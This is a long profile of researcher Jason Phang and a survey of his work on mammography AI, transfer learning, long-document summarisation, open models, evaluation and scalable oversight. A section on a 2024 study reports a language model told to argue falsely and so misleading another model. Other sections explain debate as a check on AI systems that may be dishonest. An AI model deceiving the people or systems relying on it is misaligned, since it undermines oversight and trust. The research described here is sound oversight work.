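# Jason Phang: career and research, from New York University to OpenAI

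## Who is Jason Phang, and how did his career develop?

Jason Phang is a machine-learning researcher who earned a doctorate at New York University (NYU) and then joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. His best-known work, a 2025 study on which he was first author, examines how people use ChatGPT for emotional support and how that use relates to their well-being. Until then he had published mostly on how to train and test language models, sometimes with the open research group EleutherAI, and much less often on software that reads mammograms.

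A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Once it predicts well enough, it can also answer questions, summarise documents or hold a conversation. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns from a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a particular task or behaviour. In *Investigating Efficiently Extending Transformers for Long Input Summarization*, Phang, Zhao and Liu (2022) used both stages to build PEGASUS-X, a model that summarises long documents. In most of their experiments, they pretrained on web text for 500,000 steps, in pieces of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). They then fine-tuned on much longer texts, including scientific papers of up to 16,384 tokens.

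Researchers compare such models by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Phang helped build several benchmarks at NYU.

### From Chicago to New York University

Phang earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago, majoring in mathematics, economics and statistics, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's *Jason Phang* profile. Before NYU, he worked as a quantitative researcher at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that bases its strategies on statistical analysis of markets. The profile doesn't include dates for the degree or the job, or his reasons for leaving finance.

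Phang began publishing in the autumn of 2018, with two papers written with Thibault Févry. One was about teaching a network to shorten sentences without giving it examples of shortened sentences. The other, with Sam Bowman of NYU as third author, was about adding a round of training between pretraining and fine-tuning. Neither paper shows when he began his doctorate, since people can publish from a university before they enrol in its doctoral programme.

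NYU now lists Phang under "PhD Alumni", again without a start date, a finish date or a dissertation title. The best clue to when he started is *Jason Phang*, a speaker page on Underline, a site that hosts recordings of conference talks, where he introduces himself as a fifth-year PhD student. The page is undated, but it lists hypernetworks (networks that generate some of another network's settings) among his interests, and his first paper on them came out in November 2022. By July 2024 he was publishing under an OpenAI affiliation. If his fifth year fell between those dates, he would have started the doctorate in 2018 or 2019, though this is a rough estimate.

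### Three advisers and two fields

NYU lists Bowman, Kyunghyun Cho and Krzysztof Geras as Phang's doctoral advisers. Working with them explains why his publications fall into two distinct areas.

dblp's *Jason Phang*, his entry in a large computer science bibliography, lists 39 separate works from 2018 to 2025, counting a preprint and its published version as one. The last author of a machine learning paper is usually the senior researcher who supervised it, so the last names give a fair idea of whose group each work came from. Geras is last on seven, six about breast-cancer screening and one about methods for showing which parts of an image a model relied on. Bowman is last on fifteen, all in language research. Cho published with both groups, as an author of all six breast-screening papers and of two language papers with Bowman.

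The two fields also fall in different periods. All six breast-screening papers first appeared in 2019 or 2020, though journals were still publishing final versions in 2021. Phang is listed between second and fifth among their authors. He was first author of the paper on what models rely on in images, which fits the third interest on his NYU profile, interpretability (the study of why a model gives the output it does). dblp lists no new medical work by him after 2020.

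Bowman's own career turned in these years toward alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. On Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* page, Bowman describes completing a doctorate at Stanford in 2016 on early neural network models for text and leading NYU's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024. Bowman is now on long-term leave from NYU and works on technical AI safety at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Phang's papers with Bowman changed in the same period. Earlier ones mostly dealt with what language models learn and how well it carries over from one task to another. In 2022 the two worked with others on two experiments testing whether debate helps people answer hard questions, and in 2023 they worked with Tomasz Korbak and Ethan Perez on pretraining with human preferences. The timing fits an adviser's influence, but author lists cannot show who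 influenced whom.

### Google, Microsoft and the open groups

Phang did research at large companies at least twice during his doctorate. The PEGASUS-X paper, released in August 2022, gives his affiliation as NYU, with the footnote "Work done while at Google". His co-authors, Yao Zhao and Peter J. Liu, were both in the Brain Team at Google Research. *HyperTuning* (Phang, Mao and colleagues, 2022), released three months later, presents a method that uses one model to generate the adjustments that fit another model to a task. Its footnote reads "Work done at Microsoft", and Phang's three co-authors were all at Microsoft Azure AI.

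These were most likely internships, since doctoral students commonly get such a footnote, while keeping their university affiliation, by interning for a few months. However, neither footnote uses the word "internship" or gives dates. The papers show only that Phang had done the Google research by August 2022 and the Microsoft research by November 2022. It is unclear how much earlier the work took place, and some papers take longer to write up than others, so even the order of the two positions is a guess.

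Phang listed EleutherAI, a group that builds language models and datasets in the open, as his second affiliation on the HyperTuning paper. His link with the group goes back to at least January 2021, when he was one of twelve authors of its text dataset, the Pile. On the Underline page he calls himself a research lead there. His profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, also lists him as a member of BigScience and BigCode. Both are large open collaborations, the first on language models in general and the second on models that write program code. So for several years he held both a university post and a role in an open research group, and he also spent periods in company laboratories.

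### The move to OpenAI

Two papers from 2024 suggest when Phang moved to OpenAI. In February, *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (Phang, 2024) returned to the idea from his Microsoft work, this time using Meta's Llama 2. He was the sole author, and his affiliations were the NYU Center for Data Science and EleutherAI. In July, *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2024) listed him as the third of six authors, with NYU and OpenAI as his affiliations. He probably started at OpenAI between February and July 2024, but he may have started somewhat earlier, because researchers often publish under an old affiliation after they have left. A footnote to the July paper identifies another author, James Aung, as a contractor for OpenAI at the time of the work. Phang's name has no such footnote, which suggests that he was on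 the staff.

The July paper has ties to both NYU and OpenAI. Hou and colleagues ran their experiments on QuALITY, an NYU benchmark that Phang had helped to build. It has multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average around 5,000 tokens. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. One language model had to answer with only a summary or an excerpt of the text, or with none of it, but could question a second model that had the text. When the researchers gave the second model a wrong answer presented as correct, the first model's accuracy was 15 to 23 percentage points lower than with a truthful helper. OpenAI provided access to the models, and Hou and colleagues thank Bowman for feedback.

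Phang had certainly moved to OpenAI by 8 August 2024, when the company published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, and GPT-4o was a model that OpenAI deployed in ChatGPT. The credits list Phang twice, as a core contributor on preparedness, safety and policy and as one of the people who worked on the card. Michael Lampe, Lama Ahmad and Sandhini Agarwal appear in both places too. Their names follow Phang's on the 2025 ChatGPT study, so if the dates above are right, he was already working alongside these later co-authors within months of arriving.

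Phang's current position is harder to establish. The most recent dated evidence is *Jason Phang*, an entry in the unofficial AI researcher directory LLMpeople that its editors last reviewed on 12 March 2026. They describe him as a research scientist at OpenAI who works on language models, reasoning and evaluation, and cite his homepage and GitHub page. This is weak evidence even for March, and it doesn't cover the rest of 2026.

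### How to read credit on papers with many authors

Phang is first author of ten of the 39 works dblp lists for him, including one he wrote alone. Nine of the ten date from before his first known OpenAI affiliation, and the tenth is the ChatGPT study.

In most machine-learning papers, the first author is the person who did the largest share of the work, usually by running the experiments and writing the draft. The supervisor comes last. The names in between are ordered roughly by size of contribution, but the order is negotiable. For example, on Phang's 2020 paper about carrying skills over from English to other languages, Iacer Calixto was seventh of eight authors on the preprint and second on the published version. A middle place is therefore only a rough guide to how much someone contributed. Being near the front of a very long list is a stronger sign. Phang was second of 32 authors on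 the main breast-screening paper, which Nan Wu led, and that position marks him as one of its principal contributors.

Some large collaborations don't order authors by contribution. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a benchmark built from tasks that researchers at many institutions contributed, lists several hundred authors alphabetically by first name. From that list, one can conclude only that Phang contributed something. OpenAI also listed the GPT-4o contributors alphabetically, but under headings for each kind of work, so a reader can at least tell which part of the project each person worked on.

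The ChatGPT research of 2025 is where author order matters most for judging Phang's role. It produced two papers with the same eleven authors. On one, Phang comes first, followed by Lampe, Ahmad and Agarwal, then Cathy Mengying Fang and six of her colleagues. On the other, a report on a randomised controlled trial (an experiment that assigns participants to conditions by chance), Fang's group comes first and Phang is eighth. This suggests that Phang led the first paper and contributed to the second, which Fang led.

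## What did Phang research during the doctorate?

Most of Phang's doctoral research, on both mammograms and text, dealt with how to fit a neural network to a task when labelled examples, memory or computing time are limited.

### Breast-cancer screening

Screening programmes take mammograms (breast X-rays) of women who have no symptoms. In the United States, radiologists call back 10–15% of these women for more imaging. By the figures in *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (Wu, Phang and colleagues, 2019), only about 2–8% of the women called back have cancer. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the probability of cancer in each breast, hoping to help radiologists distinguish the women who have cancer from those who don't.

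Their dataset held 229,426 screening exams from 141,473 patients, with just over a million images in total. Only 5,832 of the exams were followed by a biopsy within 120 days, and the biopsies confirmed cancer in 985 breasts. The researchers counted the breasts in all the other exams as healthy.

The size of the images was also a problem. An exam has at least four images, two angles of each breast, and each has about five million pixels. Shrinking them would blur the tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. At full size, though, the computer's memory only had room for a network with fairly few layers.

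Wu and colleagues got around this by using two networks. Radiologists had outlined the biopsied lesions visible on the mammograms. A deeper network learned from these outlines to classify small patches of 256 by 256 pixels. The researchers slid this network across each mammogram to make two heatmaps, showing the estimated probabilities of cancer and of a benign finding at each point. They then gave the main network the heatmaps and the whole images, so it could use the fine detail in the maps and still compare things that no single patch contains, such as the left and right breasts.

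They measured accuracy mainly by AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen breast with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen breast without cancer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On ordinary screening exams, the full system reached 0.895, compared with 0.840 without the heatmaps. On biopsied breasts, the full system reached only 0.850, because that group lacked the easy healthy cases.

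The researchers also ran a reader study with twelve experienced or fairly experienced radiologists, a trainee radiologist and a medical student. Each reader gave a probability of cancer for every breast in 720 exams, about half from women who had needed a biopsy. The network's AUC was 0.876, compared with an average of 0.778 for the readers and 0.860 for the best reader.

The network scored lower than the readers on a second measure, 0.318 against their average of 0.364. This measure is based on precision, the share of flagged breasts that have cancer, and recall, the share of cancers that get flagged. So the study supports the researchers' claim that the network was about as accurate as radiologists, but not a claim that it was better.

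The most useful result came when Wu and colleagues averaged each reader's probability with the network's, so that a reader's 40% and the network's 10% became 25%. The average AUC rose to 0.891, only a little above the network alone, but the precision-recall score rose to 0.431, well above either the readers or the network alone. Every reader improved on both measures. Averaging helps most when the two sets of predictions contain different mistakes, so the improvement suggests that the network and the readers each detected things the other missed.

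The test was small, with 62 cancers among 1,440 breasts. It was also artificial, since radiologists normally order more images before deciding on a biopsy. Wu and colleagues acknowledged both limits and called for clinical validation.

Phang is the paper's second author. In its list of contributions, he is among the nine people who carried out the research and the five who wrote it up, but not among the six who designed it.

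Large trials have since tested AI in real screening programmes. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report the final results of a Swedish trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to HealthDay (2026), they randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI was no worse than standard screening, and it did, so the 12% difference is weaker evidence that AI is better. ecancer reports that AI-supported screening also found more cancers without raising the false-positive rate.

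According to Lund University, the Swedish programme used the AI's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. The NYU team had averaged scores instead. In November 2026 England began a larger trial, which CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts at nearly 700,000 women over three years.

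### An extra round of training

Many language tasks also have few labelled examples. One of them, Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), asks whether one sentence follows from another and comes with only about 2,500 training examples. Fine-tuning a large model on so few is unreliable. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) proposed a remedy in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, where the acronym stands for "Supplementary Training on Intermediate Labeled-data Tasks". Phang and Févry were joint first authors. Their method is a form of transfer learning, which means using what a model learned on one task to improve it on another. For RTE, it works like this:

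1. Start with a model that has already been through pretraining on unlabelled text, such as Google's BERT.
2. Train it on a related task with plenty of labelled data. MNLI, for example, has 393,000 pairs of sentences and asks much the same question as RTE.
3. Fine-tune the result on RTE itself.

On GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, the extra step raised BERT's average from 80.4 to 81.8, the best published score at the time. It helped two weaker models more, raising OpenAI's original GPT from 74.1 to 76.9 and ELMo, an older design, from 62.2 to 65.9. BERT's score on RTE, one of the nine tasks, rose from 70.1 to 80.1 in the paper's results table, although the gain is described in the text as eight points.

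For these scores, Phang and colleagues chose the best of four intermediate tasks for each target task, or none if that worked better. This selection explains little of the gain, at least for BERT. On the data they used to choose, BERT averaged 80.8 without an intermediate task, 82.4 with MNLI as the intermediate task throughout, and 82.6 with the best choice for each target task.

The extra step also made training more reliable. With small datasets, the larger version of BERT sometimes performed close to random guessing. When the researchers trained it 20 times on 5,000 examples from a film-review task, five runs failed. Training it on MNLI first reduced the number of failures to one.

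But the method could also make BERT perform worse. After training on MNLI, BERT got slightly worse at judging whether a sentence is grammatical. When the intermediate task was spotting sentences with swapped words, its average GLUE score fell from 80.8 to 77.4.

In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020), Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues looked for a pattern in how intermediate tasks affect performance on target tasks. The paper has nine authors, and Phang is one of four joint first authors. The team tested RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on all 110 pairs of 11 intermediate tasks and 10 target tasks, running each pair three times. Without an intermediate task, the model averaged 78.2 on the target tasks. The table shows the average change from that score for six of the 11 intermediate tasks.

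| Intermediate task | What the model must do | Training examples | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | Answer questions about causes and effects in a passage | 25,588 | +2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation | 39,905 | +2.0 |
| MNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | +0.7 |
| QQP | Spot two questions with the same meaning | 363,846 | −7.1 |
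| SocialIQA | Answer questions about social situations | 33,410 | −7.9 |
| CCG | Label each word's grammatical role | 38,015 | −9.9 |

Tasks that call for reasoning and common sense tended to help, but SocialIQA, which also tests common sense, hurt performance a lot. The amount of data mattered less than the 2018 paper had suggested. Cosmos QA has about a fourteenth as many examples as QQP, and when the researchers varied the size of five intermediate datasets, they found no consistent effect.

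Pruksachatkun and colleagues also gave the trained models 25 narrow tests of language skills to find out which skills made an intermediate task useful, but they couldn't identify specific ones. Models that did badly on the target tasks also tended to do badly at noticing altered sentences, the skill closest to RoBERTa's pretraining. The researchers conjectured that harmful intermediate tasks made the model forget some of what it had learned in pretraining, though the correlation alone doesn't prove it. Some runs did no better than guessing. With three runs per pair, one such run can lower the average a lot, so the large negative numbers in the table may exaggerate the harm from a typical run.

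Researchers later continued to train models on labelled tasks after pretraining but mostly stopped searching for the best intermediate task. By 2022, as Phang and colleagues noted in their HyperTuning paper, other groups were training models on large collections of tasks at once, and these models could then handle tasks outside the collection.

### Summarising long documents

PEGASUS-X, the summarising model that Phang built while at Google, dealt with a shortage of memory. He was the first of three authors. The model is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT and most language models since. It relies on a mechanism called attention. For each token in a text, attention calculates a score for every token, and these scores determine how much each token influences the result.

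A text of 512 tokens therefore needs 512 × 512 scores, or about 262,000. A text of 16,384 tokens is 32 times as long but needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 times as many scores, about 268 million. The memory for attention grows in the same proportion.

Phang and colleagues reduced the number of attention scores by cutting the text into blocks and calculating scores only within each block. With blocks of 512 tokens, a 16,384-token document has 32 blocks of about 262,000 scores each, or about 8.4 million scores. They also added 128 global tokens, which exchange information with all the words in the text but don't stand for any of them. These add 2 × 128 × 16,384 scores, or about 4.2 million, which brings the total to about 12.6 million, roughly a twenty-first of the number full attention requires. If the document doubles in length, the total doubles, whereas with full attention it would quadruple.

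A token can't draw directly on a token in another block, even if the two are adjacent. The global tokens pass some information between blocks, but only in condensed form. So Phang and colleagues staggered the blocks, shifting the boundaries by half a block in every other layer. For example, if a text has eight tokens and each block holds four, one layer has tokens 1–4 in one block and tokens 5–8 in another. In the next layer, tokens 3–6 share a block, so token 5 can receive information from tokens 1 and 2 through token 3. Staggering adds almost no computing time.

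The team tested each change separately, scoring summaries by how many words and phrases they shared with summaries written by people. On US government reports, staggering the blocks raised the score from 36.5 to 38.1 in a model that already had global tokens. The team also compared the design with Big Bird, a more complicated way to reduce the computation attention requires. In an early test with smaller blocks, the design produced better summaries of long documents, trained almost three times as fast and used a little over half as much memory.

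In another experiment, Phang and colleagues fixed the amount of pretraining text at 131 billion tokens and varied the share that came in long passages. Training only on long passages gave worse results than training on short ones first and then long ones. For PEGASUS-X, they took an existing model pretrained on short passages and trained it for another 300,000 steps on passages of 4,096 tokens.

The finished model had 568 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It scored 38.5 on government reports, compared with 36.0 for LongT5, a Google model with three billion parameters. It also set a record on medical papers, though it beat LongT5 by only 0.2 points. On patents it scored 55.1, far below LongT5's 71.1, and it was slightly worse at summarising short news articles than the model it was based on.

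PEGASUS-X has one part for reading the document and another for writing the summary, which was still the best arrangement for summarising in 2022. General-purpose chat models, most of which have no separate reading part, have since replaced this design for summarising. But developers still commonly train a model on shorter text first and then extend it to longer text.

### One model that adjusts another

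Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, largely because of back-propagation. After each batch of examples, the computer measures the model's error and works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. It repeats this thousands of times. Methods that change only a small set of parameters need less computation, but they still require back-propagation through most of the network.

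In the HyperTuning paper, Phang, the first author, and three colleagues tried to skip this for new tasks. They trained a second network, the hypermodel, to read up to 16 worked examples of a task and produce the small set of adjustments in one go. The main model stays unchanged and runs with the adjustments added. The hypermodel *H* calculates φ = *H*(examples), and the main model *M* answers a new question *x* with *M*(*x*, φ). The adjustments φ don't depend on *x*, so one set works for every question of that kind.

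The hypermodel itself still has to learn by back-propagation, in two stages. In the first, the researchers cut 512-token passages into four consecutive pieces. The main model received only the second piece, which was very short, and had to predict the third. The hypermodel received the first and last pieces and had to turn them into adjustments that made the prediction easier. In the second stage, the hypermodel was trained on many different tasks, using a few examples of each. Skipping the first stage made the results much worse.

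Phang and colleagues tested two ways of adjusting Google's T5 model: a soft prefix, which is a set of numbers that acts like extra words in front of the input, and LoRA, which makes small changes to the network's existing connections. Prefixes worked better. On eight kinds of task that the hypermodel had not been trained on, the version with prefixes averaged 54.6. A T5 model with every parameter fine-tuned on the training tasks scored 55.4 when it was given the examples directly. On another collection, with over 1,600 tasks, the gap was wider, with scores of 43.5 and 47.6, and it grew with a larger T5.

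The gap was even wider between the hypermodel and fine-tuning on the new task itself. Ordinary prefix tuning, which uses back-propagation and the task's full training data, averaged 68.6 on the same eight kinds of task. The comparison is rough because the questions were worded differently, but the hypermodel clearly fell behind because it read only 16 examples, while prefix tuning trained on thousands. The hypermodel was more useful as a starting point for prefix tuning. When the researchers began with its output instead of random numbers, the average rose to 75.2.

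HyperTuning needed extra network parts to produce the adjustments, and those parts took a lot of training. In 2024, in the paper he wrote alone, Phang tried to do without them by using gisting, a technique from *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023). Gisting places a few special "gist" tokens between the instructions and the question, and blocks the model from using anything before them when it processes the question. During training, the model learns to compress what it needs from the instructions into the gist tokens. Afterwards one can store the gist and discard the instructions. Phang used Llama 2 and compressed worked examples into 16 gist tokens, instead of the written instructions that Mu and colleagues had compressed.

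The gist held some useful information, but much less than the examples. On the eight kinds of task, Phang's basic model averaged 55.8. Llama 2 scored 55.4 after fine-tuning without examples and 61.2 after fine-tuning with 16 examples shown in full. The basic model therefore gained less than a tenth of the benefit of seeing the examples, and the best variant, at 57.2, gained about a third.

A harder test removed the instructions and replaced the answer labels with arbitrary strings, so that "true" might become "7832" and only the examples showed what the task was. Phang's best model averaged 48.7, compared with 60.3 for ordinary Llama 2, which had no special training but could see the examples directly. Phang looked through the errors and found that the model struggled most when it had to copy something exactly from the examples, such as an unusual answer format, because a short summary loses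 that kind of detail.

As with HyperTuning, the output was a good starting point for further tuning, and reusing a stored gist takes much less compute than reusing a long set of examples. Phang still called the results "mixed". LoRA has since become a standard way to fine-tune large models, and users routinely put examples in the prompt, but training one model to generate another's adjustments has remained mostly a research topic.

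## What did Phang contribute to open models, evaluation and human oversight?

Phang did much of his other research before OpenAI in larger teams, usually not as the lead. Part of it was on making large language models available to people outside the big companies. Most of the rest was on how to tell whether a model's answers are good, including when the person checking them has less knowledge than the model.

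### EleutherAI and GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI began in July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a Discord server for people who wanted to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. It became a non-profit research institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators.

Phang calls himself a "research lead" on Underline, but it is unclear what the role involved. EleutherAI says it doesn't distinguish strongly on its server between employees, volunteers and outside collaborators, so the title doesn't show that he was on the payroll or managed anyone. The contribution statements in the group's papers are more specific, and credit him with fairly small parts of large projects. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), which describes a collection of 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources,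 credits him with measuring how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predicted the text and with advising the project.

EleutherAI then trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, on the Pile. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) described it in *GPT-NeoX-20B* and released its weights (the values of its parameters), so anyone could run it, inspect its internals and retrain it. To their knowledge, it was the largest model with public weights at the time, excluding designs that use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest earlier model that people could freely download and use had 13 billion parameters. GPT-3 was much larger, but OpenAI charged for access and kept the training data private.

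The release mattered because few groups could have trained such a model themselves. EleutherAI trained it on 96 high-end processors for 1,830 hours, or about 76 days, but running the finished model took only two powerful consumer graphics cards. Black and colleagues also released copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps during training, so that others could study how it changed.

Companies that withheld their models' weights usually cited the risk of misuse. Black and colleagues replied that safety researchers need access to large models, and that companies and governments able to train one are far more likely to do large-scale harm with it than a random individual. They accepted that releasing a model could speed up work on more powerful AI, but expected their release to have little such effect because the leading companies already had stronger models. That argument only works for a model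 some way behind the best. They also warned that their case for releasing this model depended on the particular circumstances.

Phang is tenth of the 17 authors, but the names after the first three are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The contribution statement lists him once, with Stella Biderman and Leo Gao, for experiments on the tokenizer, and does not credit him with the model's design or training. The tokenizer, which Black built, cuts text into tokens. It can turn a run of up to 24 spaces into a single token, so indented code takes up fewer tokens than it did with GPT-2's tokenizer.

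### Testing language models

Phang also helped write EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, software that runs benchmarks on different models in a consistent way. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which Phang wrote with 29 others, shows why consistency matters. The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice science questions in two common formats. In the first, the model sees only the question, and the software checks which answer the model rates as most probable. In the second, the model sees the options and picks a letter. Switching from the first format to the second raised the score of Mixtral-8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, from 56.7% to 81.3%, and lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%. Many developers don't report which format they use, though here it changed Mixtral's lead from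 19 points to 55.

At NYU, Phang helped with several other studies of models and of the people who build them. Alicia Parrish led *BBQ* (2021), a benchmark of 58,492 questions that test whether a model relies on social stereotypes, both when a text leaves the answer open and when it supplies the answer. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) still used the benchmark. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) found that versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 were poor at predicting their own answers to other prompts. The models also often changed a final answer when the researchers replaced steps of a problem with the model's own results for those steps. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 active language-technology researchers and found them almost evenly split on whether artificial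 general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, should be a priority for their field.

QuALITY, the benchmark of questions about long stories and articles, had more influence on Phang's later work. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write ten questions about it. Five other people then tried each question, with 40 seconds to look at the text and five more seconds to answer. A separate group read the whole text with no time limit and checked that each question had one clear answer. Writers earned a bonus when most of the hurried readers got a question wrong and the careful readers got it right.

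The final set has 6,737 questions, about half of them in the hard category. On a sample, the majority answer of three careful readers was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the best model the team tested on the full benchmark. On hard questions, the figures were 89.1% and 46.7%. Phang was fifth of the eleven authors, and the first three shared first authorship.

QuALITY doesn't require quite as much reading as its design suggests. *L-Eval* (2023), a paper introducing a later benchmark, found that the right paragraphs were enough to answer most of QuALITY's questions. Pang and colleagues' own careful readers also judged that only 26% of the hard questions needed a third or more of the text. But a person in a hurry still can't find the right paragraphs, which made QuALITY useful for a different kind of experiment.

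### Can debate help people judge answers?

Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge AI work they could not easily check unaided. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, because the opposing system can find flaws the judge might miss and has a reason to point them out. If so, people could get reliable answers even from systems that know more than they do and aren't always honest.

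Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version of debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Parrish and Harsh Trivedi shared first authorship with Ethan Perez, who later worked with Phang on pretraining. Phang was sixth of seven authors. Fourteen freelance writers played the part of the AI systems. They read the QuALITY stories and argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, in at most 500 characters, and added one to three short quotations as evidence. They earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer.

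The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story to choose between a right and a wrong answer. They saw either the story alone, the story with quotations picked by the debaters on both sides, or the story with both the quotations and the debaters' arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments, so the quotations were useful but adding the arguments didn't help. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers reported mistrusting the arguments.

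Parrish and colleagues themselves raised the objection that each writer had argued without answering the other side, so nobody exposed the false arguments, which is the step that is supposed to make debate work. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, again including Phang, 2022) added this step by having new writers rebut the earlier arguments. Sixteen judges, selected for doing well in a trial round, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer.

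Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a statistically significant effect on judges' accuracy. With only the story and quotations, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The researchers then changed the payments so that answering was worthwhile only if judges were at least 75% sure. The error rate fell to 13.7% without the arguments and 13.3% with them.

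These are good reasons to doubt that a short written exchange helps people with this kind of task, but much weaker evidence against debate in general. Sixteen judges are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The comparison was also a demanding test of debate, because the judges who saw no arguments still got the quotations the debaters had chosen, which are arguably a large part of what a debate provides. The debaters were freelancers writing one or two short pieces, whereas developers could train an AI system on thousands of debates.

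Researchers later trained language models by having them debate copies of themselves about long texts, with another language model as the judge (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). On questions they classed as hard, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate, and 56.7% of the time after hearing a single adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. On easy questions, the figures were 82.5% and 73.5%.

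Most of that gain seems to come from hearing both sides, rather than from the sides answering each other. When the judge separately heard two advisers arguing for opposite answers, it was right 62.0% of the time on hard questions and 82.2% on easy ones, close to the results for debate. Debates with one turn also worked as well as debates with two, so the disappointing results of 2022 probably weren't due to a lack of further rounds. A more likely explanation is that the 2022 work compared debate with a person who has the story and a set of well-chosen quotations, which is harder to improve on than a single adviser who may be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which cites the single-turn experiment, adds another positive result, judging by its title.

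### Human feedback from the start

Phang also worked on a project that tried to change what a model learns, whereas debate checks answers from an existing model. Tomasz Korbak led the project, and Perez was the last of the eight authors. Angelica Chen, who had worked with Phang on QuALITY and the first debate experiment, was third and Phang was sixth.

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate whatever is in its training text, including insults, people's private details and bad code. Developers usually correct this afterwards with human feedback, meaning people's judgements of model outputs or a scoring model that stands in for them. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the feedback during pretraining instead. They compared five ways to do this, and the best overall was conditional training:

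1. Run an automatic scorer over every sentence of the training text, or every line if the text is program code.
2. Put a "good" tag in front of each piece that scores above a threshold and a "bad" tag in front of the others.
3. Pretrain the model on the tagged text in the usual way. It still learns from the bad text, but it also learns which tag goes with which kind.
4. When using the model, start it off with the "good" tag.

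Ordinary pretraining raises *p*(*x*), the probability the model assigns to the training text *x*. Conditional training raises *p*(*c*, *x*), the joint probability of the tags *c* and the text, and the finished model then samples text from *p*(*x* | *c* = good).

The team tried this on three problems: offensive language, personal information such as names and email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's official style guide. They used small models with 124 million parameters, and took the training text for the first two problems from the Pile. On offensive language, the average probability of toxicity that the scorer gave a passage fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Models trained this way did as well as ordinary ones on general language tests but were worse at writing working code. Deleting the bad text was a strong alternative and gave the cleanest code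 style, but on two of the three problems it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did.

The most important comparison was with models that received feedback only later in training. Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through the training text and used feedback for the remainder, so every model saw the same amount of text. The score for personal information (lower is better) was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the second half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. The researchers also had another model search for prompts that would draw out personal information. The model with feedback from the start took ten rounds of this search to leak as much as the model with late feedback did after one, but its leakage kept increasing with no sign of levelling off.

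These results support the idea that it is better to keep a model from learning bad behavior than to train it out later, but the evidence has limits. No person judged the outputs. The "human preferences" in the title were two automatic detectors and a style checker, and the researchers used the same tools to train and grade the models, so a model could have learned to satisfy a tool without fully solving the problem. The results also leave out reinforcement learning, the kind of late feedback companies relied on most, in which a model produces its own text and training strengthens whatever scores well. Korbak and colleagues tried it but couldn't get competitive results. Their models were also small. GPT-NeoX-20B, itself no longer large, has about 160 times as many parameters. There was some early evidence that the idea works at larger scale, since Google had reported good results on toxicity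 after tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model.

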